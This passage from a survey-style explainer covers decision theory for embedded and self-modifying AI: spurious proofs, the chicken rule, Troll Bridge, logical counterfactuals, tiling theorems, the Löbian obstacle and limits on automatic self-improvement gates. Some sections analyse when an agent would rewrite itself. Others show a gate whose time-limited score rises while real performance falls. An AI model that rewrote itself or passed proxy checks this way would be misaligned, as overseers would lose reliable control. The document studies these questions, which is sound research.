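Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent turns down the $10. More thought won't correct this, since every step of the proof is valid, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got.

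People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who is sure they will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but they still see that $5 is less. Demski and Garrabrant chose the example because the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet a natural way to formalise "what would happen if" leads it to pick the smaller one. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck this way.

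### Can an agent avoid proving its own choice?

One remedy is to have the agent look for short proofs first and act on the first one that shows what each action pays. It then takes the $10, because there is a short proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. If someone replaces the environment with a program that does the same thing in a roundabout way, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

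Proof-based UDT instead orders its search by outcome. It first searches for a proof that either action yields $10, and such a proof exists for taking the $10. If the agent found a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved something false.

Another remedy is the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing outcomes, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would therefore make it take the $10, so no such proof can exist if PA is consistent. Proof-based UDT has something like this rule built in. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, which is a reason to take it.

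Benson-Tilsen studied agents of this kind in a predictable universe, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises the results. If the agents search for proofs in a simple order and know that order, an algorithm can predict what they will do. For this class of agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

The chicken rule prevents an agent from being certain of its choice, but the agent's expectations about its other options can still be unreasonable. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the path on the left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Because going right has a positive probability, the agent can work out what to expect if it does. It expects that it would be malfunctioning and that this would cause harm, so it keeps going left even if the path on the right is better.

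Another option is "epsilon-exploration", in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon, and learns from the result. An agent that faced the five-and-ten problem repeatedly would soon discover that taking the $10 pays $10. However, these experiments show only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may fail to foresee a random theft, or forgive it as a one-off, so experiments can make stealing look profitable even though the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

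### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem that defeats agents using the chicken rule. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but it can also take a worse route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the purely logical version, the agent gets 0 for not crossing, +10 for crossing if PA is consistent, and −10 for crossing if PA is inconsistent.

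Mathematicians have very good reasons to think that PA is consistent, so crossing should be worth 10. The agent looks for proofs of what each action is worth and takes the action with the highest value it can prove. PA can prove the following about it:

1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing leads to 0 or +10.
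3. PA has then proved that crossing leads to two different payoffs, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also verify that it does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does.

The agent therefore stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, since the agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski does not object to the refusal itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

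In a second version, the agent uses probabilities, so it can take risks. It assigns a probability of zero to anything that logic refutes. If it assigns zero to either crossing or not crossing, it does that very thing, which is another form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. It would then never cross to maximize expected utility, so if it crossed, it would have to be because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would blow up. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing leads to −10.

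An agent that weighed the risks and thought the bridge had a 1% chance of blowing up would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it would cross. Demski's agent values crossing at −10, however likely it thinks it is that its logic is unsound. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point.

Experience doesn't solve the problem either. Demski describes a learning agent that crosses safely for a long time, collecting 10 points per crossing, then finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

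The problem was first stated mathematically, without a troll. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could help separate the real consequences of an action from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds with a universe in which one action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents a dilemma for an agent that sees a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent that goes along with such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent willing to defy them is vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

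### Is it a mistake not to cross?

A commenter on Demski's post argued that the agent's reasoning is sane when put in plain words. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger will force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and so decides against the move. This is bad reasoning, because the player should work out what the move leads to before treating it as a sign of incompetence. The reader answered that players whose skill varies from day to day have good reason to be wary of moves that look foolish. Demski conceded this, but maintained that it makes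 no sense to expect later blunders if those blunders are the only reason the move looks foolish.

Another reader distinguished between predicting and choosing. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. That doesn't mean the agent should use the same inference to decide whether to cross. Demski similarly compares crossing, as a symptom of bad logic, to smoking in the smoking-lesion problem, where an EDT agent avoids a harmless pleasure because it would be a symptom of disease.

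Some supporters of proof-based decision theory reply that the agent can reasonably think it controls whether PA is consistent, so the problem is unfair. This is hard to accept for the purely logical version, where the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fact of arithmetic. That makes the problem fair by the standard Yudkowsky applied to Newcomb's problem, and a program that crossed without any reasoning would collect 10 points. The charge of unfairness is stronger against the probabilistic version, where the troll reacts to the rule that made the agent cross.

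The problem tests theories about counterfactuals, though Demski doesn't expect many AIs to meet such a troll. Any theory that evaluates an act by adding it to what the agent knows and working out the consequences may fail the test.

### Is there a right answer to find?

The search for logical counterfactuals may have been misguided, as Jessica Taylor argues in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). Taylor's example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. The robot feels that it could have taken action Y instead, but in a world where it did, code A would have to return something that it doesn't return. Taylor thinks that nobody will find a good theory of such worlds, because reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction.

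One of Taylor's alternatives is "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can still ask what follows if it does X or Y. Once it has worked out its choice, these questions become trivial. Proof-based UDT fits this view, but so do spurious proofs. This view also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision, because an observer with more computing power may already know what the other agent will do and so have no real alternatives to compare.

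Taylor's other alternative is "policy-dependent source code". If the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been something other than A, so there is no contradiction. A critic in the comments described an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always has a payoff of 10, and going right, which has a payoff of 5. To consider going right, it must imagine being a program that goes right despite a lifetime of evidence in favour of left. Such programs might exist mainly in very different worlds, where going right has a payoff of 100, in which case the agent would go right. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that a program designed to maximise its payoff would choose the smaller one. Taylor has since said that the idea works less well than it seemed in 2020.

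Demski and Garrabrant also consider whether there might be no correct counterfactuals. A person who sets up a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which may make the right answer look more objective than it is. But Demski and Garrabrant think that calling counterfactuals an invention of the agent still wouldn't explain how intelligent agents manage to make good decisions in the real world.

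### Learning counterfactuals

The axioms of probability rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs without settling what to believe about tomorrow's weather. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers a similar middle way for counterfactuals. On the most permissive version, which Eisenstat favoured for some time, an agent may believe almost anything about the actions it doesn't take, as long as it is right about the one it does. Such an agent can cross the troll's bridge, because the Löbian argument fails when a proof that crossing leads to −10 no longer forces the agent to expect −10.

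But this agent may never learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the boxes hold $1 and $10, the predictor is perfect and the game repeats. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The agent might believe, as a CDT agent does, that taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 1 + 10p. Its observations never contradict these beliefs. If it takes one box and gets $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. If it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that it would have got nothing by taking one box.

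Demski rejects the permissive theory for another reason. If an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a "Dutch book", a set of bets it will accept but that lose it money whatever happens. This argument seems to favour EDT, which uses conditional expectations directly, but an EDT agent fails at Troll Bridge.

Demski therefore proposes that an agent should learn its counterfactuals separately, constrained to match its conditional expectations in the situations it actually encounters. The two could still differ within a hypothetical argument. At the troll's bridge, the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing both start at 10. In the Löbian argument, the agent supposes that it has a proof that crossing leads to −10. This lowers its conditional expectation, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent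 might then cross for a good reason, so the argument fails and the proof never appears.

Demski had not worked out how to build such an agent. One idea was to use bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action they depend on, so that untested beliefs like the one about the $11 would bring no profit. Even a complete version would not have been updateless, so it would not have handled counterfactual mugging.

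### Using conditional probabilities instead

The most developed recent work does not use logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent has beliefs about which "universe" it inhabits, where a universe includes the agent itself. The agent evaluates actions as an EDT agent does, so it cooperates with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

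This offers an answer to the question of how an agent could recognise its copies and near-copies. The agent's prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which two agents share code is shorter to describe than one in which they are unrelated, because the description needs to include the shared code only once. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between an agent's policy, π, and its environment, ν, roughly as:

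K(π) + K(ν) − K(universe) + a constant

Here K is the length of the shortest description. If the policy and the environment each take 1,000 bits to describe and the whole universe takes 1,100, the similarity is about 900 bits plus the constant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always links an agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about its environment, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

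Dividing by zero is not a problem in what Meulemans and colleagues call "fully supported" universes, where every action always has some chance of happening, but an agent that almost never takes an action has little evidence about its results. They prove that their agents approach a state in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take, so an agent could keep leaving the $10 on the table. It could also run into the old chewing gum problem if it treats its choice as evidence about its genes.

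An agent that treats its actions as evidence can fail to learn even a very simple environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is predicting, while the variant, "joint AIXI", uses one simplicity-based prior for its actions and observations together. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in an environment where the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1, there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule.

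Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities always add up to one solves the problem in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it does so in environments that involve chance. Their proof also assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself.

They are more optimistic about a version of AIXI with a "reflective oracle", a device that lets agents make consistent predictions about worlds containing agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device. The device avoids the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found, but the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, which they consider a serious limitation. These agents also learn about themselves by prediction, not by searching for proofs about their own code, so the original Troll Bridge argument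 does not apply to them directly. In early 2026, supporters of FDT were still discussing whether this approach formalizes their theory, and they regarded logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

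## Would such an agent keep its decision procedure when it can rewrite itself?

Even an agent that could work out exactly what follows from each of its options might conclude that its best option is to become a different kind of agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The name comes from the way tiles repeat one pattern across a surface. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem wants to replace CDT, so CDT does not tile for that agent.

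A safety proof for an AI that rewrites itself would work like a proof by induction, with two parts:

1. The first version has the desired property.
2. Any version with the property produces only successors that also have it.

If the first version of an agent has a property, and every version that has it passes it on to the next, then all versions have it. Designers can examine the first version directly, but the second condition concerns later versions that nobody has built yet. Tiling would establish much of the second condition, because an agent whose properties tile doesn't want to remove them, though it could still damage them by accident.

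A property rarely tiles by itself. Suppose designers prove that an AI will avoid harming people, and the proof relies on the AI's method of predicting the effects of its actions. If the AI later switches to a faster but less accurate method, the proof no longer applies, even though the AI's goals haven't changed. Everything the proof relies on has to tile too, so researchers usually study whole agent designs.

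Demski and two coauthors similarly define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A claim of trust only makes sense relative to a list of possible modifications. The two agents may be one machine at different times, but they could also be a person and an AI. In that case the question is whether people would have any reason to wish they had built the AI differently.

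### Trusting a successor you cannot predict

Someone who writes a strong chess program can expect it to beat them without knowing what moves it will make. If they could predict every move, they would play as well as the program does. An AI that builds a more capable successor is in the same position.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It requires a theory of tiling to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do, since an agent that could check everything its successor would ever do would have little need for it. The agent has to base its trust on more general facts, such as how the successor chooses its actions.

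Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modeled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, and found that the most straightforward way of doing this fails. Yudkowsky announced their paper on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), as the second publication in the series "Open Problems in Friendly AI".

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, where "safe" stands for whatever its designers want to guarantee. It writes its proofs in a formal system, T. It is now considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent's reasoning goes like this:

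1. To build the successor, the agent must prove that building it is safe. It therefore has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be.
3. It does know the successor's rule. If the successor takes some action b, then T proves that b is safe.
4. The agent now needs to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". It has to prove, for every action b open to the successor, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.
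5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about b only if it can already prove that b is safe.
6. The agent can therefore complete the argument only if T already proves that every action open to the successor is safe.

If any of those actions is dangerous, a reliable system won't prove it safe, so the agent can't approve the successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when nothing is wrong with the successor, which may be an exact copy of the agent. The agent has the same difficulty with its own future decisions, because they will also depend on proofs it hasn't seen yet.

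Adding an axiom that everything T proves is true doesn't help. The agent can then trust a successor that uses T, but it still can't trust one that uses the new, stronger system. If the designers write the axiom so that it also covers the system it belongs to, Löb's theorem lets the agent prove every statement, including that any given action is safe.

### Successors with weaker proof systems

A partial solution is to give each successor a weaker system than its parent. T₀ is Peano Arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus, for each statement, the axiom "if T₀ proves this statement, it is true". T₂ is T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on.

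An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁. At step 4, the agent needs to know that an action is safe if T₁ proves it safe, and T₂ includes this as an axiom. The successor can in turn approve one that uses T₀, but an agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor by this method.

The designers must therefore decide in advance how many generations to allow. An AI that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can approve a chain of at most a thousand successors. Self-improvement is meant to produce more capable machines, but each successor uses a weaker proof system than its parent. It may have to reject a useful action because it can't prove the action safe, even if its parent could.

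James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) tries a different approach. Instead of proving that its successor's actions will be safe, the agent only has to prove that proofs of their safety will exist. It can prove this about a successor that acts only on such proofs, so it never has to infer "it is true" from "T proves it". The designers still have to make that inference, because they have to believe that what T proves is true. Payor credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier and expects the method to be brittle.

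### Replacing proof with probability

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. The proof of the theorem repeatedly combines two provable statements to get a third. Suppose we replace "provable" with "at least 95% likely". If two statements are each 95% likely, the probability that both are true may be as low as 90%. A conclusion that depends on both may therefore fall below 95%, so the proof fails. An agent can then believe that actions it comes to consider safe usually are safe, without Löb's theorem forcing it to consider every action safe.

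Armstrong removed an obstacle to tiling but did not prove that anything tiles. The gap was awkward for UDT because much of its appeal was that an agent using it should not need to bind itself. As late as August 2024, the post *In defense of open minded UDT* acknowledged that UDT had no known tiling theorem, so it was still unclear whether the theory was reflectively consistent. *Understanding Trust*, dated March 2025, set out to fill the gap.

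### A theorem for UDT 1.1

*Understanding Trust* bases its results on a simple model of self-modification. For example, a robot might make one choice in the morning and another in the evening. In the morning it can either clean the workshop or use a soldering iron on its own circuits to determine what it will do in the evening. In the evening it either patrols or charges its battery.

In the model, every self-modifying action has a harmless imitation. The robot can pretend to solder, and no observer could tell the difference. One can then turn any policy that includes self-modification into one that doesn't, by replacing the soldering with the pretence and writing the fixed response into the policy. Demski and coauthors call this new policy the "effective policy". If the robot's policy is to solder in "charge" and then patrol, its effective policy is to pretend to solder and then charge,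 because the soldering would have overridden the plan to patrol.

The theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The robot's payoff may depend on what it does, but not on whether it really soldered or only pretended to.

Theorem 1 is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof is short:

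1. Take any policy that includes self-modification, and call it π.
2. The effective policy of π includes no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy.
3. π and its effective policy therefore have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. So for every policy with self-modification, there is one without it that is just as good.

A UDT 1.1 agent that never strictly prefers to rewrite itself can still be indifferent about it. In that case, it might rewrite itself unless its designers made it break ties by staying the same.

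The theorem needs some fairness assumption, because otherwise an environment could reward agents just for rewriting themselves. But Policy Fairness is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose another AI can read the robot's circuits and will trade only with machines that have hardwired a promise to pay. Acting as if it had made that change no longer works as well for the robot as actually making it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

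The theorem also holds for any utility function and any prior. An agent that wants to fill the world with paper clips has no more reason to rewrite itself than one that wants people to flourish. Because the agent judges every rewrite by its original prior, it won't find any reason to replace a bad prior that it couldn't already see at the start. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski counts the need to supply a prior as a real drawback of UDT. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs, although CDT also needs causal information.

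Demski and coauthors do not find Theorem 1 very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its morning and evening responses in a single calculation, so the robot in the morning never has to trust a later decision. The Vingean principle, however, is about agents that still have some thinking to do.

### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, because it chooses its response to each observation separately and is uncertain about its other responses. It does not tile in general, as the problem with the red and green buttons shows. If the agent is confident enough that it will press red on its second turn, it presses red on the first as well and gets $5, although pressing green twice would pay $10. If it can also press green and rewire itself to press green again on the second turn, it does so, because that option is worth $10.

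Theorem 2 rules out such cases by adding a second assumption, Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers that response alone. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse on each turn.

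Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one for some observation. Its effective policy would be just as good overall, by Policy Fairness. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation would look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response involves no self-modification, so the preference could not have been strict.

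This proof gives the agent little reason to trust itself, because its conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Demski and coauthors call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable." They wanted the agent to reach the conclusion by thinking about how it decides.

### An agent that reasons about its own procedure

Theorem 3 reaches the same result for UDT 1.0 from five different assumptions:

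- **Limited Self-Modification:** each self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as pretending to do it when the agent would give the fixed response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent expects its procedure for finding the best pair of responses to do at least as well as the best pair, even before it knows which pair that is. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
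- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response that looks best for one observation by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that will be.

The robot makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose its choices have these values, and that soldering wastes a little of the morning:

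| | Patrols in the evening | Charges in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans in the morning | 10 | 8 |
| Pretends to solder in the morning | 9.9 | 7.9 |

The robot considers soldering in "charge". The proof compares this with leaving its circuits alone:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering in "charge" is worth the same as pretending to solder and then charging, which is 7.9.
2. If the robot is going to charge in the evening, its best morning action is worth at least that much. Cleaning is worth 8.
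3. The best pair of actions is worth at least as much again. Cleaning and then patrolling is worth 10.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects to get at least 10 if it cleans now and later does whatever belongs to the best pair. It can expect this before working out that the evening action is patrolling.
5. By Action Coordination, the evening action in the best pair is the one that will look best when the robot considers the evening by itself.
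6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot will take that action anyway. So cleaning and leaving its circuits alone is worth at least 10, and the robot has no reason to solder.

The same argument works for any other values that satisfy the assumptions. It also follows at least the letter of the Vingean principle. In the morning, the robot doesn't know what it will do in the evening, but it trusts its later self because it knows how that self will decide.

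### Which assumptions are too strong?

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which assumes the robot knows how good its evening decision will be without knowing what that decision is. Demski and coauthors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the assumption "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle.

The argument fails if the robot has even a little doubt about its own reasoning. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miscalculate in the evening and charge when it should patrol. Cleaning and leaving itself unmodified is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. Soldering in "patrol" is worth 9.9, so the robot solders. It will do this whenever it puts the chance of a mistake above 5%. A machine with limited computing power will often have good reason for doubts of this size.

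The limits on self-modification matter just as much for a Friendly AI. Theorem 3 covers a robot that fixes one future response. An AI that installed a better planning method would change its responses to countless observations at once, the kind of rewrite that originally worried people. Demski and coauthors call their restrictions "obviously severe" and expect that others can relax them considerably. They don't expect them to disappear, because an agent would have to wait forever to see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

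The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues at MIRI proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. A more realistic theorem would need an account of how an agent should reason about calculations it hasn't finished.

An earlier version of Theorem 3, given in an appendix, assumes that learning one of the agent's responses never changes which other response is best. Under that assumption, the robot's best evening action could not depend on what it did in the morning. Action Coordination is less demanding, but it still excludes the button problem, where red looks best on each turn but the best pair includes green.

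Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes a sequel, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The original theorems treat self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects the agent knows with certainty. In the sequel, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent assigns a probability to this. That is closer to a real machine, which could damage itself while moving a heavy box. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a 2026 project on when a model of human scientific and philosophical progress should trust a model of AI progress.

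### Could an agent learn to trust its own choices?

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) extends the 2025 theorems and tries to replace Faith in Joint Argmax with something an agent could acquire by learning. Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics at a National Academy of Sciences who also works in quantitative finance, published it on a personal website. Because it is one student's work, it deserves less confidence than a result that several groups have worked through.

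The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so an error at that step carries over to the conclusion without growing. If the agent undervalues its later choice by ε, it can prefer self-modification by at most ε. In the robot's case, self-doubt lowers the value it assigns to leaving itself alone from 10 to 9.8, so ε is 0.2. The robot then prefers soldering by 0.1, which is within the limit.

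Ed then supposes that the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns what each pair of responses is worth. Under certain conditions, the average error over all rounds so far shrinks towards zero, and so does the average strength of the agent's preference for rewriting itself.

However, an average can hide rare exceptions. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and never in between. After a million rounds, this has happened only seven times, so the average is close to zero, but it never stops happening. A safety proof has to cover every round, because a single bad rewrite could affect all the later ones.

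The result also keeps Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness, and it needs one further condition. Ed offers three choices:

- The probability of each response to one observation does not depend on the response to the other.
- The action the agent takes is at least as good as the alternatives whatever its other response is. The agent can check this for itself, but it may settle for a policy that isn't the best overall.
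- The agent commits itself to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

An agent that commits to exploring can reach the best policy without the other two conditions, provided that the average reward for each pair stays the same over time. Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn what an irreversible rewrite is worth by pretending to make it and giving the fixed response later, so it doesn't need to try the rewrite itself. But an AI in the real world can't safely try everything, since some actions are disastrous the first time. An agent that makes only one decision can't use this approach.

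Another limitation, which Ed lists as an open question, is that these results only cover agents that keep the same system of beliefs after being rewritten. If a successor formed beliefs in its own way, as a more capable one very likely would, the agent would have to compare two sets of estimates, and the central argument would need revising.

### Can a machine verify its own improvements?

Designers might try to avoid these questions with an automatic gate, a program meant to accept a proposed rewrite only if it is an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate "sound" if it never accepts a rewrite that isn't an improvement, and "complete" if it never rejects one that is. They prove that no gate that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for every possible rewrite.

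The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it to find out what the gate will decide about the replacement itself:

- If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0. It scores no better than the current program, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement.
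- If the gate rejects the replacement, the replacement outputs 1. It would have been an improvement, so the gate has rejected a real one.

A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as not all behaviours score the same. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are old and that this part of their result is close to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether other programs have a given property of behaviour, unless all of them have it or none do. If friendliness is a property of behaviour, no gate can accept all and only the friendly successors.

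Letting the gate flip coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either, because one could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer, which would give a gate of the kind already ruled out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome replacement harder to write, but the replacement still exists. Even a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and can read the code that generates the list, must sometimes fail.

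None of this contradicts the tiling theorems, which are about whether an agent would want to rewrite itself. The robot in Theorem 3 never has to sort all possible programs into good and bad. The impossibility result also doesn't rule out a long chain of safe rewrites, because safety requires only that the gate be sound, and even a gate that rejects every rewrite is sound.

A more useful gate would accept a rewrite only if it came with a proof of improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only when it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate has to miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a replacement beats a program that never outputs 1 requires proving that the program never outputs 1, and for some programs this is true but unprovable. The designers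 of a Friendly AI might accept missed improvements for the sake of safety, although these would be a serious disadvantage if the AI had to compete with less cautiously designed machines. The Gödel machine would also meet the Löbian obstacle if it considered a successor that relied on an equally strong proof system.

The result changes for real gates, which have time limits. A gate that considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time can test them all. The trick replacement no longer works, because it would have to run the gate as part of itself, and the gate takes longer than the time allowed for each proposal. Such a gate can be both sound and complete for the score it measures, which counts only what a program achieves within that time.

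That score can rise while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites, each of which speeds up one slowly solved task enough to meet the limit but makes the program fail at another. With ten tasks, the series begins and ends like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit (the gate's score) | Solved, but too slowly for the gate | Not solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
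| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 rewrite | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 rewrites | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 rewrites | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every rewrite the gate accepts meets its measure, and nobody is trying to deceive it, yet by the end the program can do only half of what it could do at the start. A safety proof by induction therefore can't rely on each version passing the test unless the test measures the property the designers care about. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss in this example. They leave open how quickly performance could decline if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of checks.

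An approval step that consults a person is not a computable procedure in the sense used in the theorems, so they don't apply to it. They therefore don't rule out human oversight, but they also don't show that a person would judge the rewrites correctly.

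## How should an updateless agent treat mathematics it has not yet worked out?

An updateless agent evaluates its options using the beliefs it started with, which must include beliefs about mathematics. How a world-program would run if the agent returned a certain output is a mathematical fact, but the program may take far too long to run, so the agent needs probabilities for facts it hasn't worked out. Dai left these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" module, the M in the formulas McAllister gives, and anyone building the agent has to specify how that module works.

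Ordinary probability theory is little help. Its axioms require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A logically implies B, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so an agent that obeyed the probability axioms would give "the trillionth digit is even" a probability of 0 or 1 before calculating anything. No real machine can do this, and a sensible one would start at about 50%. Such a machine has logical uncertainty, uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what it already knows but that it hasn't yet worked out.

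### A mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on finding the digit even. The agent might suspect Omega of choosing a digit that favors Omega. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) suggests that Omega could first ask the agent for a random number, before the agent knows the game, and use that number to pick the digit.

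Before calculating the digit, the agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it is with a coin. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is even. Should it still pay?

The case against paying is stronger with a digit of pi than with a coin, because the coin could have landed the other way but the digit could not have been different. The agent seems to be giving up $100 for a version of itself that couldn't exist. One reader of Demski's 2024 essay *In defense of open minded UDT* would pay on a coin but was inclined never to pay on a digit of pi, reasoning that a universe with a different digit would contradict other things we observe.

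However, suppose Omega plays the game a thousand times, with a different digit each time. About half the digits will be odd, so an agent that always pays will receive about $5,000,000 and pay about $50,000. An agent that refuses whenever it has found the digit to be even will get nothing. The $5,000,000 comes from digits that really are odd, so an agent can want it without believing in impossible worlds. Omega must still predict what the agent would do if it found an odd digit to be even, which is a logical counterfactual. It could perhaps do this by running a copy of the agent and feeding it a false result.

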